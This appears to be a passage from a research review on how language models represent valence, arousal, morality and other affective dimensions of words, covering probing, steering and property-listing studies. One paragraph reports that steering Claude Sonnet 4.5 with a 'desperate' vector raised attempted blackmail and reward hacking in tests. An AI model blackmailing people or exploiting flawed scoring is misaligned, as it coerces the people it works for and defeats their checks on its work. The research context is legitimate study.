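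A person who learns that a stranger is beautiful may assume that the stranger is kind. Overlaps like this make it hard for researchers to isolate one dimension, because an effect of steering a model along "kindness" could come partly from general pleasantness.

### Valence and arousal in activations

Several studies in 2026 started from emotions instead of scales between opposites. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions such as joy, anger and gratitude. They asked Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B to classify each comment and recorded the model's activations when it answered correctly.

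Researchers trained a simple classifier for each pair of emotions to distinguish them using a language model's activations, and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. If the classifier for joy and anger were right 95% of the time and the one for joy and love only 70%, joy would be further from anger than from love. They drew a two-dimensional map from these distances, then rotated and resized it to match the human valence and arousal ratings in ANEW as closely as possible.

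The emotion labels were shuffled 2,000 times and the fitting repeated to test whether the match was better than chance. The match was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32, and 34 of the 80 layers in a much larger, instruction-tuned Llama model. The maps were roughly V-shaped, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, much like the U-shaped relation between valence and arousal in word norms.

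This comparison used only 17 emotion words, and neighbouring layers are so similar that they hardly count as separate tests. The models also classified only 14% to 21% of comments correctly. The maps show that the activations arrange emotions in a recognisable way, but they give little information about ordinary words such as *siesta* or *librarian*.

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested a much larger vocabulary in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026). For each of 27 emotions, they averaged a model's activations for texts expressing it and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, and fitted two directions that predicted those ratings from the averaged activations. They then scored 44,728 words along these directions and compared the scores with the human ratings in the second version of NRC VAD.

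In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context that a single word doesn't provide. This can't fully explain the low correlation, because the human raters also saw words without context and agreed closely, and GPT-4o matched people's arousal ratings well when it rated single words. A direction fitted to 27 emotions may transfer badly to words such as *abduction*, which is high in arousal but doesn't name an emotion. A probe fitted to thousands of rated words, each shown in a sentence, would be a fairer test of how much information about arousal the activations contain.

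Even with emotion words in context, arousal is harder to recover. In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) tested versions of Qwen3, Ministral 3 and Gemma 3 without instruction tuning on people's accounts of their own feelings, written in English, Spanish, French or Mandarin. Their measure scores a probe higher if it predicts ratings accurately after seeing only a few examples, which makes it harder for the probe to succeed by memorising words.

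Valence was easier to recover than arousal in all three models and all four languages. Noisy ratings probably don't explain this gap in English, because the arousal ratings came from the second version of NRC VAD and are highly reliable. For French and Spanish words, the probes predicted the ratings of their English translations better than the French and Spanish ratings. Ries and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent English speakers' view of valence more strongly. For French, another possible reason is that the ratings did not come directly from native speakers.

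The valence direction also varies between models. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one in each of 14 models from nine short emotional stories and their paraphrases. In Qwen3-4B, it also separated positive from negative film reviews well without further fitting. The directions correlated at 0.995 between different sizes of Qwen3, but at only 0.585 on average between model families. The researchers could not detect a valence direction in three older, small models.

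### What steering changes

Sun and colleagues also steered models with their two directions. They used 130 neutral prompts, such as factual questions and story openings, and had another program score the output's valence and arousal from 1 to 5. Steering Llama towards pleasantness raised the valence score by up to 0.75, and steering it towards unpleasantness lowered the score by up to 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50 and barely affected valence. Steering valence either way also raised arousal, which fits the same U-shape. Steering along the two directions also changed how often models refused requests or agreed with a user's opinions.

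Choi and Weber steered the large Llama model towards joy or anger while it followed the instruction "Write one sentence." Three people, who did not know which condition each sentence came from, rated the valence of 80 sentences from 1 to 10. The average was 7.29 for sentences steered towards joy and 1.08 for those steered towards anger. But the anger sentences were mostly incoherent, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. The comparison also had no unsteered sentences, so the joy sentences may be pleasant partly because of the model's normal style.

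These experiments show that later layers respond to valence when researchers add a large amount of it, but not how much the model normally relies on valence. To find that out, researchers would need to remove the valence direction and see what the model could no longer do.

Anthropic studied its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). As Choi and Weber describe the study, the researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and averaged its activations to get a vector for each emotion. The main dimension along which these vectors differed correlated with valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with arousal ratings at 0.66.

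Steering with these vectors changed the model's behavior as well as the tone of its text. The vector for "desperate" made the model more likely to attempt blackmail in tests. It also increased reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. The vector for "calm" reduced both.

This is stronger evidence about word meaning than a correlation would be. A vector built from stories about desperate people affects what the model does when it has to make a choice, so the vector seems to include something about how desperate people behave, not just which words occur near *desperate*. A model could learn this from text because writers describe what desperate people do.

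The same explanation makes the result poor evidence of feeling. A model needs to represent a character's desperation to predict the character's next action, whether or not it feels anything itself. Anthropic's researchers also found separate representations for the emotions of the person currently speaking and those of the other person in a conversation, so an active emotion vector need not be about the model. Sun and colleagues say that they use valence and arousal to model the activations, and make no claim about experience. These experiments do not settle whether models feel anything, because a model that does might have such vectors too.

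Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 further after its initial training on text, so the findings from RoBERTa and from models without instruction tuning are better evidence that text alone can produce a representation of valence.

### Searching through thousands of features

All these methods begin with words or texts that a researcher has chosen to represent a dimension. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a small number of directions chosen from thousands. These directions are called features, and many respond to a recognisable subject, such as food or family. Researchers can look for features that track human ratings without choosing the directions in advance.

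Chlapanis and colleagues did this for the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. They took 425 nouns that scored high on sensory and bodily experience, emotion, socialness or abstractness in existing norms. They had another model write ten sentences ending with each noun, then removed the noun. To narrow the search, they kept only features that were active just before the missing word for at least five nouns of the same kind.

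They then measured these features on the 751 nouns from Troche, Crutch and Reilly's ratings. They prompted the model to list properties of a word, without mentioning the 14 rated dimensions. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with people's ratings. The correlations were lower for space, quantity and time.

The researchers chose the best feature for each dimension with the same ratings that they used to score it. Anyone who tries enough features will find some that match by luck. If *N* features have nothing to do with a set of ratings for *n* words, the highest correlation among them will be roughly

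$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

For 10,000 features and 751 words, this is about 0.16. The formula assumes independent features whose values aren't heavily skewed, but real features are often zero for most words, which can make chance matches larger. Still, luck alone is very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.6. It could more easily inflate a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.65, which is enough to bias the comparison with the model's own stated ratings.

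A feature can also correlate highly with a dimension without representing it. The more abstract of the 751 nouns tend to involve emotion, thought and morality together, so a feature that responds to abstract words in general could correlate with all three. In the few layers that the public can inspect online, the example feature for socialness responds mainly to words for family, although words such as *parliament* and *waiter* are also social, and it correlates with the ratings at only 0.375. The example for internal states is more convincing. It responds to pleasant and unpleasant emotions and to motivation, and correlates at 0.647.

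When Chlapanis and colleagues fixed the best features at a high level in the smaller model, the model listed more properties of the matching kind. The increase was 14.7% for social properties and 9.4% for emotions and other internal states. This supports the link between the features and those subjects. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because both models come from one family and a sparse autoencoder captures activations only approximately.

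### Morality and agency

Morality was one of the 14 dimensions in that search, but a feature that matched the morality ratings could instead represent emotion or abstractness. More specific evidence comes from whole sentences. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a separate probe for each of six moral foundations, the five used in the moral dictionaries plus liberty. Each probe distinguished sentences about one foundation, such as care or loyalty, from neutral sentences of similar length and topic. The models were small, came from the research institute Ai2, and had no instruction tuning.

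The six moral directions were mostly distinct but had something in common. The average cosine between them was 0.26, or an angle of about 75 degrees. If the models represented only that a sentence was about morality, the directions would be nearly identical, with cosines close to 1. If the models represented the foundations as unrelated, the cosines would be close to 0. Directions for a set of non-moral concepts, built in the same way, averaged only 0.013.

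That common part could be moral relevance or emotional intensity, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the non-moral comparison does not rule out emotional intensity. A better control would use emotional sentences with no moral content, such as a description of a shipwreck in a storm. The directions are also uncertain because each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences, all generated by another language model.

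*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* also studies passages of text, so neither study tests whether activations predict people's ratings of single words for moral relevance. The 2026 paper includes a direction for social norms as a control, which could help distinguish morality from rules in general.

Direct evidence on agency is even scarcer. Sun and colleagues leave dominance to future work. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports better control over the dominance of generated text than prompting achieved. However, the program that measured dominance estimated it by looking up words in NRC VAD, and its estimates correlated with the reference ratings at only 0.51. The result might therefore reflect a change in vocabulary more than a representation of power.

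Ries and colleagues' comparison of emotion words gives an indirect hint that language models represent power. In all three models, the closest neighbours of English *frustrated* included *angry*, while those of Spanish *frustrado* included words for discouraged and distressed. Earlier research on speakers of the two languages had found the same contrast and described anger as a higher-power emotion. But anger and discouragement also differ in arousal, so the comparison does not isolate power.

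These studies also do not separate felt control from power. To separate them, researchers could fit one probe to Warriner and colleagues' dominance ratings and another to Mohammad's, then test both on the same activations. Goals, needs and bodily action would each require a separate probe.

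## Do models draw on affect when nobody asks for a rating?

When leading language models list the properties of abstract words, they mention emotions and other internal states less than half as often as people do, although they rate words for emotion fairly well when asked. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover dimensions such as emotion on request but do not draw on them spontaneously as people do. In two property-generation experiments, they gave 21 instruction-tuned models tasks that other researchers had given to people.

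### Coding a list of properties

The human data for the first experiment come from *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts* (Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer, 2018). In that study, 60 people at Ulm University in Germany wrote down associations, properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns such as *theory* and *criticism*. Ten people responded to each of 296 words. They were told to list about four properties per word and avoid synonyms, and they gave 3.37 on average.

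Two trained coders then sorted the properties. The researchers illustrate the scheme with *sympathy*:

| Property | Reason for the code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| hug | A bodily action | Sensorimotor |
| friends | Involves several people | Social |
| joy | An emotion | Internal state and emotion |
| sun | Related to sympathy but doesn't describe it | Verbal association |
| karma | Another abstract concept | Verbal association |

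Suppose one person lists *hug*, *friends*, *joy* and *sun* as properties of *sympathy*, and another lists *hug*, *joy* and *karma*. The first list is split equally between sensorimotor, social, internal and verbal properties, at 25% each. The second is a third sensorimotor, a third internal and a third verbal. The average of the two is about 29% sensorimotor, 29% internal, 29% verbal and 13% social. In the study, each word's profile is the average over the ten people who listed properties for it.

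The internal category covers thoughts, motives and evaluations as well as affect. Verbal association is also broad, because it includes abstract words that describe the concept well, such as *equality* for *justice*, even though equality is arguably part of what justice means. A high verbal share therefore doesn't show that a model is merely repeating words that occur near each other in text.

Chlapanis and colleagues used English translations of 293 of the words, leaving out *sympathy* because it served as the example in their prompt. They asked each model for four properties per word and repeated this ten times, to match the ten people. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did the coding. The table shows the average shares for people and three leading models:

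| | Sensorimotor | Internal | Social | Verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 33% | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 14% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% | 14% | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35% | 8% | 9% | 48% |

The models' average sensorimotor and social shares are close to people's, but a model can get an average right while assigning those properties to the wrong words. So for each of the four categories, the researchers correlated people's and models' shares across the 293 words, then averaged the four correlations. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.375, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97.

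Larger models did no better overall. The correlation rose from 0.28 in the small version of Llama 3.1 to 0.38 in the large one, but fell from 0.30 to 0.20 in GPT-OSS. Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters had the second-highest correlation, 0.373, ahead of every leading commercial model.

### Giving clues to a partner

The second experiment repeats a study by Kelly, Kenett and colleagues, *Conceptual structure of emotions* (2024). Participants had to give five short clues from which a partner could guess a word. For *dejected*, the sample clues included *slumped* and "feel hopeless". Synonyms were again ruled out, and participants were also told not to list whatever came to mind, so the task is closer to writing a definition than to reporting spontaneous thoughts.

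The coding scheme also differed, separating clues about what kind of thing a word names, what that thing is like, the situations it belongs to, and introspection. On 235 abstract words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reached a correlation of 0.37, compared with a human ceiling of 0.92. Llama 3.1 70B, the best model in the first experiment, came fifteenth with 0.24. Agreement with people was low in both experiments, but not much can be concluded from which model came first.

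About half of the 235 words name emotions. Kelly and colleagues found that the properties people gave for emotion words varied less than expected, which might make those words easier for a model to match. The combined score for all 235 words doesn't show whether models do worse on emotion words than on other abstract words.

The researchers also tested 119 concrete words. The models' correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, so even the best model fell far short of the human ceiling, which was also 0.92 for these words. The researchers argue that the gap is specific to abstract concepts, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the task of listing properties, whether the word is abstract or concrete.

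### Rating and listing the same words

The contrast between good ratings and poor lists could be an artefact, because the rating test used different words, including concrete ones, and had a different human ceiling. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore compared the two tasks on the 93 words they share, using only the three kinds of content that both measure: sensorimotor, internal and social. The results are averages over the 21 models:

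| Task | Correlation with people | Human ceiling | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.58 | 0.74 | 78% |
| Listing | 0.31 | 0.97 | 32% |

The ceiling for listing looks too high. The researchers had to estimate it with a formula because the German study published only summary figures for each word. A reliability of 0.97 with ten people per word would mean that two individuals' shares correlate at nearly 0.8, which is implausible when each person gives only three or four properties. For the clue-giving task, the researchers had every participant's answers and about 30 people per word, and the ceiling of 0.92 implies a correlation of only 0.29 between two individuals.

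If the German participants were about that consistent, the reliability for ten of them would be about 0.80 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The models would then reach about 38% of the ceiling when listing, which is still only half of what they reach when rating.

Comparing people's ratings with the properties they list would also help. People may rate a word as highly emotional and still list few emotional properties for it. If the ratings and lists match poorly on these 93 words, people's lists must depend on something besides the dimensions they rate, and a model could represent those dimensions well but list different properties than people do.

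### Could the coding create the gap?

Using a model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the coder is an obvious weakness, so two of the researchers hand-coded 2,077 properties from three leading models. The two researchers agreed on 69% of the properties, and Gemini matched the hand-coded labels on 67%. Replacing Gemini's codes with the human ones changed the models' correlations with people by an average of 0.014 and the category shares by about two percentage points.

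In the German study, coders also counted a property as internal if it described someone's character and implied an evaluation. The instructions for the model coder omit that part of the definition. A word like *stubborn* could therefore be coded as internal when a person listed it but not when a model did. Hand-coding would not reveal this inconsistency if the researchers also used the shorter definition.

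The coding in the clue-giving experiment is easier to trust. Its model coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the original human labels on 69% of about 47,000 properties that people had listed, while two human coders had agreed with each other on 64%. Models agreed with people about as little in that experiment, so coding is unlikely to be the main cause of the low agreement. It could still exaggerate the gap between models and people, because one coder labelled all the models' properties and other coders labelled the people's. Having the same model code both sets would show how much.

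The models' profiles of abstract words resembled each other more than they resembled people's, probably in part because the models share a way of describing these words. Shared coding could also help explain the resemblance, but the same coder labelled the models' properties of concrete words, and for those words the models agreed with people about as well as with each other.

### Prompts, list length and training

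Chlapanis and colleagues asked three leading models for eight or twelve properties to test whether models mention feelings only after their first four answers. With twelve, the share of internal properties rose from 13.5% to 16.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 7.6% to 8.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stayed at 13.5% for GPT-5.4. The share for people was 32.5%. Most of the models' additional properties were sensorimotor or social.

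The researchers also changed the wording of the request. Telling a model to recall moments when it had personally experienced the thing lowered its agreement with people, from 0.26 to 0.16 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling it to write the first things an ordinary person would associate with the word raised agreement for two of the three models, most of all for Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 0.27 to 0.34. So part of the gap depends on whether a model describes a concept or predicts what people would write, but most of it remains either way.

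People were also told not to give synonyms, so that instruction alone can't explain the difference. It could still affect models more than people if models would otherwise produce near-synonyms.

Post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) seems to contribute. The researchers compared two small models before and after it. The versions without post-training could not reliably follow the original prompt, so both versions received three worked examples in the same format:

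| | Correlation with people | Internal share | Verbal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, text prediction only | 0.41 | 24% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B, with post-training | 0.37 | 17% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B, text prediction only | 0.45 | 23% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B, with post-training | 0.36 | 18% | 44% |

Both text predictors came closer to people than any of the 21 instruction-tuned models did in the main test. Their internal shares were also closer to the human 33%. Assistants may have lower shares because they learn to answer in the style of a dictionary or an encyclopedia. This seems a more natural explanation than text lacking the emotional side of abstract words, since assistant training would then be unlikely to lower the share.

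The worked examples complicate this comparison. Examples chosen to emphasise one category shifted the text predictors' answers towards it by six to eight percentage points, and the assistants' by three to four. The examples in the table were the same for both versions, but they may have influenced the text predictors more. The verbal share was also far above the human 26% in both versions, so post-training is at most part of the explanation.

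In two pairs of Qwen3 models, the versions trained on images as well as text agreed with people slightly less than the text-only versions did, although the paired models may differ in other ways too.

### One typical answer or a hundred different ones

A language model can also misrepresent the associations people make with a word because it gives nearly the same answer every time. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared people's free associations from Small World of Words with those of three models. They gave each model each of 490 cues 100 times, to match the 100 people who had responded to each cue, and analysed the first response.

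People gave an average of 38 different first responses per cue. Mistral 7B gave 14.5, Llama 3.1 8B gave 6.8, and the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave 1.4. For *beach*, 47% of people answered *sand*, and Qwen answered *sand* every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single prototypical person because it nearly always gives the same response to a cue, usually one that is common among people.

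Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable answers more likely, did not fix this. At the highest temperature, Qwen still gave only 2.6 different responses per cue, while Mistral gave 34, but Mistral's were much less typical of people.

This matters for emotional content, which the study didn't measure. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 respond to *funeral* with *death*, 30 with *sad* and 30 with *black*. A model that always gives the most common response will answer *death* 100 times. None of its responses name an emotion, while 30% of people's do. But the model may still have learned that *sad* is a common response.

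Such uniformity could also lower the emotional share of models' property lists, but two results from Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that it is a minor cause. First, the internal share barely rose in longer lists, even though a model that lists twelve properties has room for *sad* after *death* and *black*. Second, when the researchers combined the lists of all 21 models, as if each model were a different person, the correlation with people was 0.39, hardly above that of the best single model.

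### Do lists reveal what a model represents?

Some aspects of a concept are hard to put into words, so *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* (2012) warns against reading the properties people list for a concept as "a verbatim readout of semantic representations". With a language model, researchers can check how much its answers reveal by also examining its activations.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this with eight instruction-tuned models and 5,000 common English nouns. In a free-association task, each model gave five associated words for each noun 126 times. In a forced-choice task, each model received a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Each noun had 313 of these trials, which paired it once with every other noun. The two tasks took more than 17 million trials in total.

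The researchers then used representational similarity analysis to check whether the same pairs of nouns were similar in a model's answers and in its activations. The average correlation was 0.43 for forced choice but only 0.18 for free association. FastText vectors, which are not derived from any of these models, did slightly better than free association, at 0.20.

Forced choice led free association by the most for abstract categories, by about 0.30 for nouns about thinking, attributes and feelings, compared with about 0.13 for plants, animals and food. A model's free associations are therefore an especially poor guide to how it represents the words on which its property lists differ most from people's. This supports Chlapanis and colleagues' distinction between what a model represents and what it produces freely, and it means that a lack of feelings in the lists is weak evidence about how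 the model represents those words.

Schiekiera and colleagues give a statistical reason why free association did poorly. When a model can answer with any word, two nouns often share no responses, so their similarity comes out near zero whether they are distantly related or unrelated. Forced choice compares every noun with every other, which makes it better at measuring distant relations. The two tasks were almost equally good at identifying a noun's closest neighbours. On average, 20% of a noun's five closest neighbours in forced choice were also among its five closest in the activations, compared with 18% for free association. Free associations therefore contain some information about a model's representations, but mostly about close relations.

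### The affect in models' own associations

A feeling can influence a response that doesn't name it. For example, a model that responds to *funeral* with *coffin* hasn't named an emotion, but it has stayed close to the cue's valence because both words are unpleasant. To detect this, researchers have to measure the affect of the responses rather than count how many name emotions.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested this indirectly. They built association vectors from the free associations of people and of three models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku). They then predicted each word's valence, arousal, dominance and concreteness from the ratings of its nearest neighbours, as earlier studies had done with human associations. The models' associations contained information about all four properties, but human associations predicted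 each one better.

Human associations also predicted concreteness better than the models' associations did, so the models' weakness was not specific to affect. The models' less varied responses could be part of the reason, because they leave fewer words for two cues to share. Among the models, Mistral predicted the three affective properties best and Llama worst, which fits Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that Mistral's responses are more varied. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did better than Llama despite using an unusually narrow range of words, so variety isn't the whole explanation.

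Vintar and Javoršek (2025), in *The truth is no diaper*, studied valence directly, in Slovenian. They chose 40 cues from the Slovenian part of Small World of Words: 20 very pleasant words, such as *freedom* and *happy*, and 20 very unpleasant words, such as *violence* and *pain*. They asked three models for three associations with each cue. The overlap with people's responses was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 18% for Llama 3.3 and 14% for GaMS-9B, a model adapted to Slovenian. These figures should be judged against the overlap between two sets of human responses, which is typically no more than 40%.

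The researchers looked up the valence of each response in an existing word list, on a scale from 0 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant). The averages were:

| | Pleasant cues | Unpleasant cues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| GaMS-9B | 0.71 | 0.25 |

The models' responses followed the valence of the cue even though nobody asked about feelings, and in most cases they followed it more closely than people's responses did. This contradicts the view that affect influences models' responses only when someone asks about it.

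However, this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the models were more sensitive to feeling than people. Vintar and Javoršek point out that people often respond with an opposite, such as *good* for *bad*, while the models almost never did. A small share of opposites is enough to produce the difference. If 13% of people's responses to unpleasant cues were opposites averaging 0.9, and the rest averaged 0.29, like the responses of Llama and Claude, the overall average would be 0.37.

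The models also tended to respond with near-synonyms, which usually share the cue's valence. For *dangerous*, they restated the cue with words such as *risky* and *hazardous*, while people named things that someone might be afraid of, such as *dog* and *man*. The study used only 40 cues, all at the extremes of valence, so it can't show what happens with ordinary words.

The Slovenian results are compatible with those of Chlapanis and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. If a model responds to *violence* with *brutality*, that very unpleasant word would lower the average valence in the Slovenian study. In the property-generation experiment, a coder would probably classify it as a verbal association because it is another abstract concept. A model's responses can therefore closely match a word's valence while rarely mentioning the fear, anger or relief that people connect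 with the word.

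## Do the ratings explain human behaviour and brain activity beyond text measures?

Adding human ratings to text measures improves predictions of which words people judge similar, how quickly they recognise words, and which words produce similar brain activity. But most of these studies used weak text measures, such as word frequency or the plain cosine between older word vectors. The ratings clearly matter outside the rating task, but better text measures might supply much of the same information.

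Most of the research described so far tries to predict ratings from text. This can show whether text contains the information in the ratings, but that information might matter only when someone asks for a rating. Suppose people rate *librarian* as calm only because the question makes them picture a quiet room. A text vector that failed to predict the rating would then miss nothing about how people ordinarily understand the word. A stronger test is to combine ratings with text vectors to predict something else, such as behaviour or brain activity. If the ratings improve the prediction, they contain information that affects how people respond to words even when they aren't rating them.

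### Judging which words are alike

In *Visual and Affective Multimodal Models of Word Meaning in Language and Mind* (2021), De Deyne, Navarro and colleagues ran this test on similarity judgements. They showed 40 people 100 sets of three abstract words, such as *bliss*, *madness* and *paranoia*, and asked them to pick the two most closely related in meaning. Another 40 people did the same for concrete words, such as *falcon*, *flamingo* and *penguin*. The words in each set came from one category, so a model could not succeed just by telling birds from furniture.

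The researchers used word2vec vectors trained on 2.16 billion words of subtitles, books, magazines and web pages, and association vectors from Small World of Words. They added nine affective ratings per word to each set of vectors. Six were Warriner and colleagues' averages for valence, arousal and dominance, calculated separately for men and women, and the other three were Mohammad's.

They scaled the text vector and the list of ratings to length 1, multiplied the ratings by a weight *w* and the text vector by 1 − *w*, and joined the two end to end. The cosine between two words is then a weighted average of their cosines in the two sources:

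$$\cos=\frac{(1-w)^2\cos_{\text{text}}+w^2\cos_{\text{affect}}}{(1-w)^2+w^2}$$

As an invented example, suppose *happiness* and *misery* have a text cosine of 0.60 and an affect cosine of 0.85, while *happiness* and *joy* have a text cosine of 0.55 and an affect cosine of 0.99. *Happiness* is closer to *misery* on text alone, but with *w* at 0.5 the combined cosines are 0.725 for *misery* and 0.77 for *joy*, so it is closer to *joy*.

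The researchers also tested the vectors on three existing collections of similarity ratings for pairs of words. The table shows correlations with people's judgements:

| | Text | Text and affect | Associations | Associations and affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of three concrete words | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Sets of three abstract words | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Abstract pairs, SimLex-999 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
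| Abstract pairs, SimVerb-3500 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Abstract pairs, MTURK-771 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

For the sets of abstract words, text alone explained 43% of the predictable variance, and adding affect ratings raised this to 61%. Associations alone explained 75%, and adding affect ratings to them made no difference. Affect ratings received about two-thirds of the weight in the best mixture with text, but only 0.3% in the best mixture with associations.

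De Deyne and colleagues conclude that word associations already incorporate affective information. Their own experiment supports this better than the existing datasets do. On those, adding affect to the associations improved results slightly, by 0.06 on SimLex-999 and 0.04 on SimVerb-3500. The associations therefore seem to contain most of the relevant affect, but perhaps not all of it.

The researchers chose the weight for the ratings that gave the best fit to the same judgements they were predicting. A weight of zero would reproduce the original score, so adding the ratings could never make the result worse. Gains of 0.01 or 0.02 therefore mean little, but fitting a single weight is very unlikely to produce a gain of 0.12 or more on hundreds of pairs by chance.

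For abstract words, affect still added 0.17 when the researchers used GloVe vectors trained on a larger text collection of 840 billion words. For concrete words, they added information from photographs of the things named, and the larger collection cut the gain from 0.12 to 0.06. A very large amount of text therefore seems to supply some of the missing visual information, but not the missing affect.

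Yet the antonym problem could explain this pattern even if the text vectors are not missing any affective information. Opposites still occur in similar contexts when there is more text, and adding nine affective ratings gives valence more weight in the cosine even if the vectors already contained it. The large gains on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500 fit this explanation, because the people who rated those pairs were told to judge strict similarity and ignore other kinds of relatedness, such as the close relation between *happiness* and *misery*.

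The small gain on MTURK-771 is also consistent with this, although affect ratings could add little for those pairs because the words vary little in valence. About 92% of the words fall in the middle half of Warriner and colleagues' valence scores, compared with 65% for SimLex-999 and 45% for SimVerb-3500.

A fairer baseline would replace the human ratings with estimates of valence, arousal and dominance that a linear probe derives from the text vectors. If these estimates improved similarity predictions as much as the human ratings did, the text vectors would already have contained the information. De Deyne and colleagues compared the ratings only with plain cosines. They also did not add ratings of socialness or moral relevance, so their results cover only valence, arousal and dominance. In a preliminary test, scores for basic emotions such as anger and fear added very little.

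### Judging risks

Judgements of risk involve affect more directly. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, had 1,506 people rate how risky or safe 1,004 things are, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. A separate group of 2,360 people answered nine questions about each one, such as whether people are exposed to it voluntarily, whether they can control it, how much they dread it, and how fatal its consequences are. Psychologists have used such questions to study risk for decades.

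The researchers then fitted penalised linear probes to predict the average risk ratings of items that the probes had not seen:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Best single set of text vectors (GloVe) | 71.9% |
| Two sets of text vectors, average over all pairs | 74.1% |
| Associations | 74.9% |
| GloVe and associations | 79.4% |
| The nine ratings | 81.8% |
| The nine ratings and associations | 91.0% |
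| The nine ratings, GloVe and associations | 90.6% |

Adding the nine ratings to the text and association vectors raised the explained variance in the risk ratings from 79.4% to 90.6%. The risk ratings have a reliability of 0.995, so noise can't account for why the vectors alone explained less.

This is a large gain over a good baseline, but the outcome is itself a rating, and some of the nine questions, such as the one about fatality, are close to being questions about risk itself. The gain therefore shows that well-chosen questions are useful, but it is weaker evidence about whether text misses a general dimension of meaning such as valence or dominance.

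The comparison between associations and text is more informative. Text vectors combined with associations explained 79.0% on average, 5 points more than two sets of text vectors did. Associations had about the same advantage for valence across the psychNorms database. In both cases, part of the advantage could come from the two text sources sharing more of their errors than text and associations do.

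Hussain and colleagues also examined what the nine ratings missed. They correlated 11 affective norms, including valence, arousal, dominance and fear, with the risk ratings, and the absolute correlations averaged 0.40. The average fell to about 0.15 when they correlated the norms with the errors left after predicting risk from the nine ratings, and to about 0.06 when they added GloVe and associations to the prediction. GloVe and associations therefore supplied affective information that the nine ratings had missed, even though one of those ratings was about dread. A few affective norms still correlated with the final errors, which suggests that they might add a little more.

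The most advanced model in the text baseline was BERT, so the baseline did not include a modern language model. BERT explained only 67.7%, less than word2vec. The researchers gave it each item after the question "How risky or safe is the following?", so presenting the word alone does not explain the poor result.

### How quickly people recognise words

People judging similarity or risk think about what words mean, and may consult their feelings as they do in a rating task. Word recognition avoids this. In a lexical decision task, people press a button to indicate whether a string of letters is a real word, and are not asked how pleasant it is.

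In *Emotion and language*, Kuperman, Estes and colleagues (2014) combined average response times for 12,658 words with Warriner and colleagues' ratings. They controlled for each word's frequency, the number of films and programmes it appears in, its length, the number of words spelled or pronounced like it, and the age at which people learn it. People recognised unpleasant words more slowly than pleasant ones, and exciting words more slowly than calm ones. Each difference was about 55 milliseconds from one end of the rating scale to the other for the rarest words, and nearly zero for the most common words.

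After removing the effects of the other controls, the researchers found that frequency alone explained 24.4% of the variance in response times. Adding valence raised this to 26.3%, and adding arousal instead of valence raised it to 24.5%. When people read words aloud, valence added only 0.2 percentage points and arousal 0.1.

Two percent is small, but most other properties of meaning add even less. In a subset of 1,083 one-syllable words, valence added 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for how easily people can picture a word and 0.3 for how strongly it evokes a sensory experience. Valence still added 1.1 points after the researchers controlled for all the other semantic properties they tested.

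The text measures here are mainly counts of how often and how widely a word occurs, which contain little information about whether the word is pleasant. The study therefore shows that valence affects recognition even after accounting for word frequency, but not whether human ratings are needed to measure valence. Researchers could test this by replacing the ratings with valence estimated from text.

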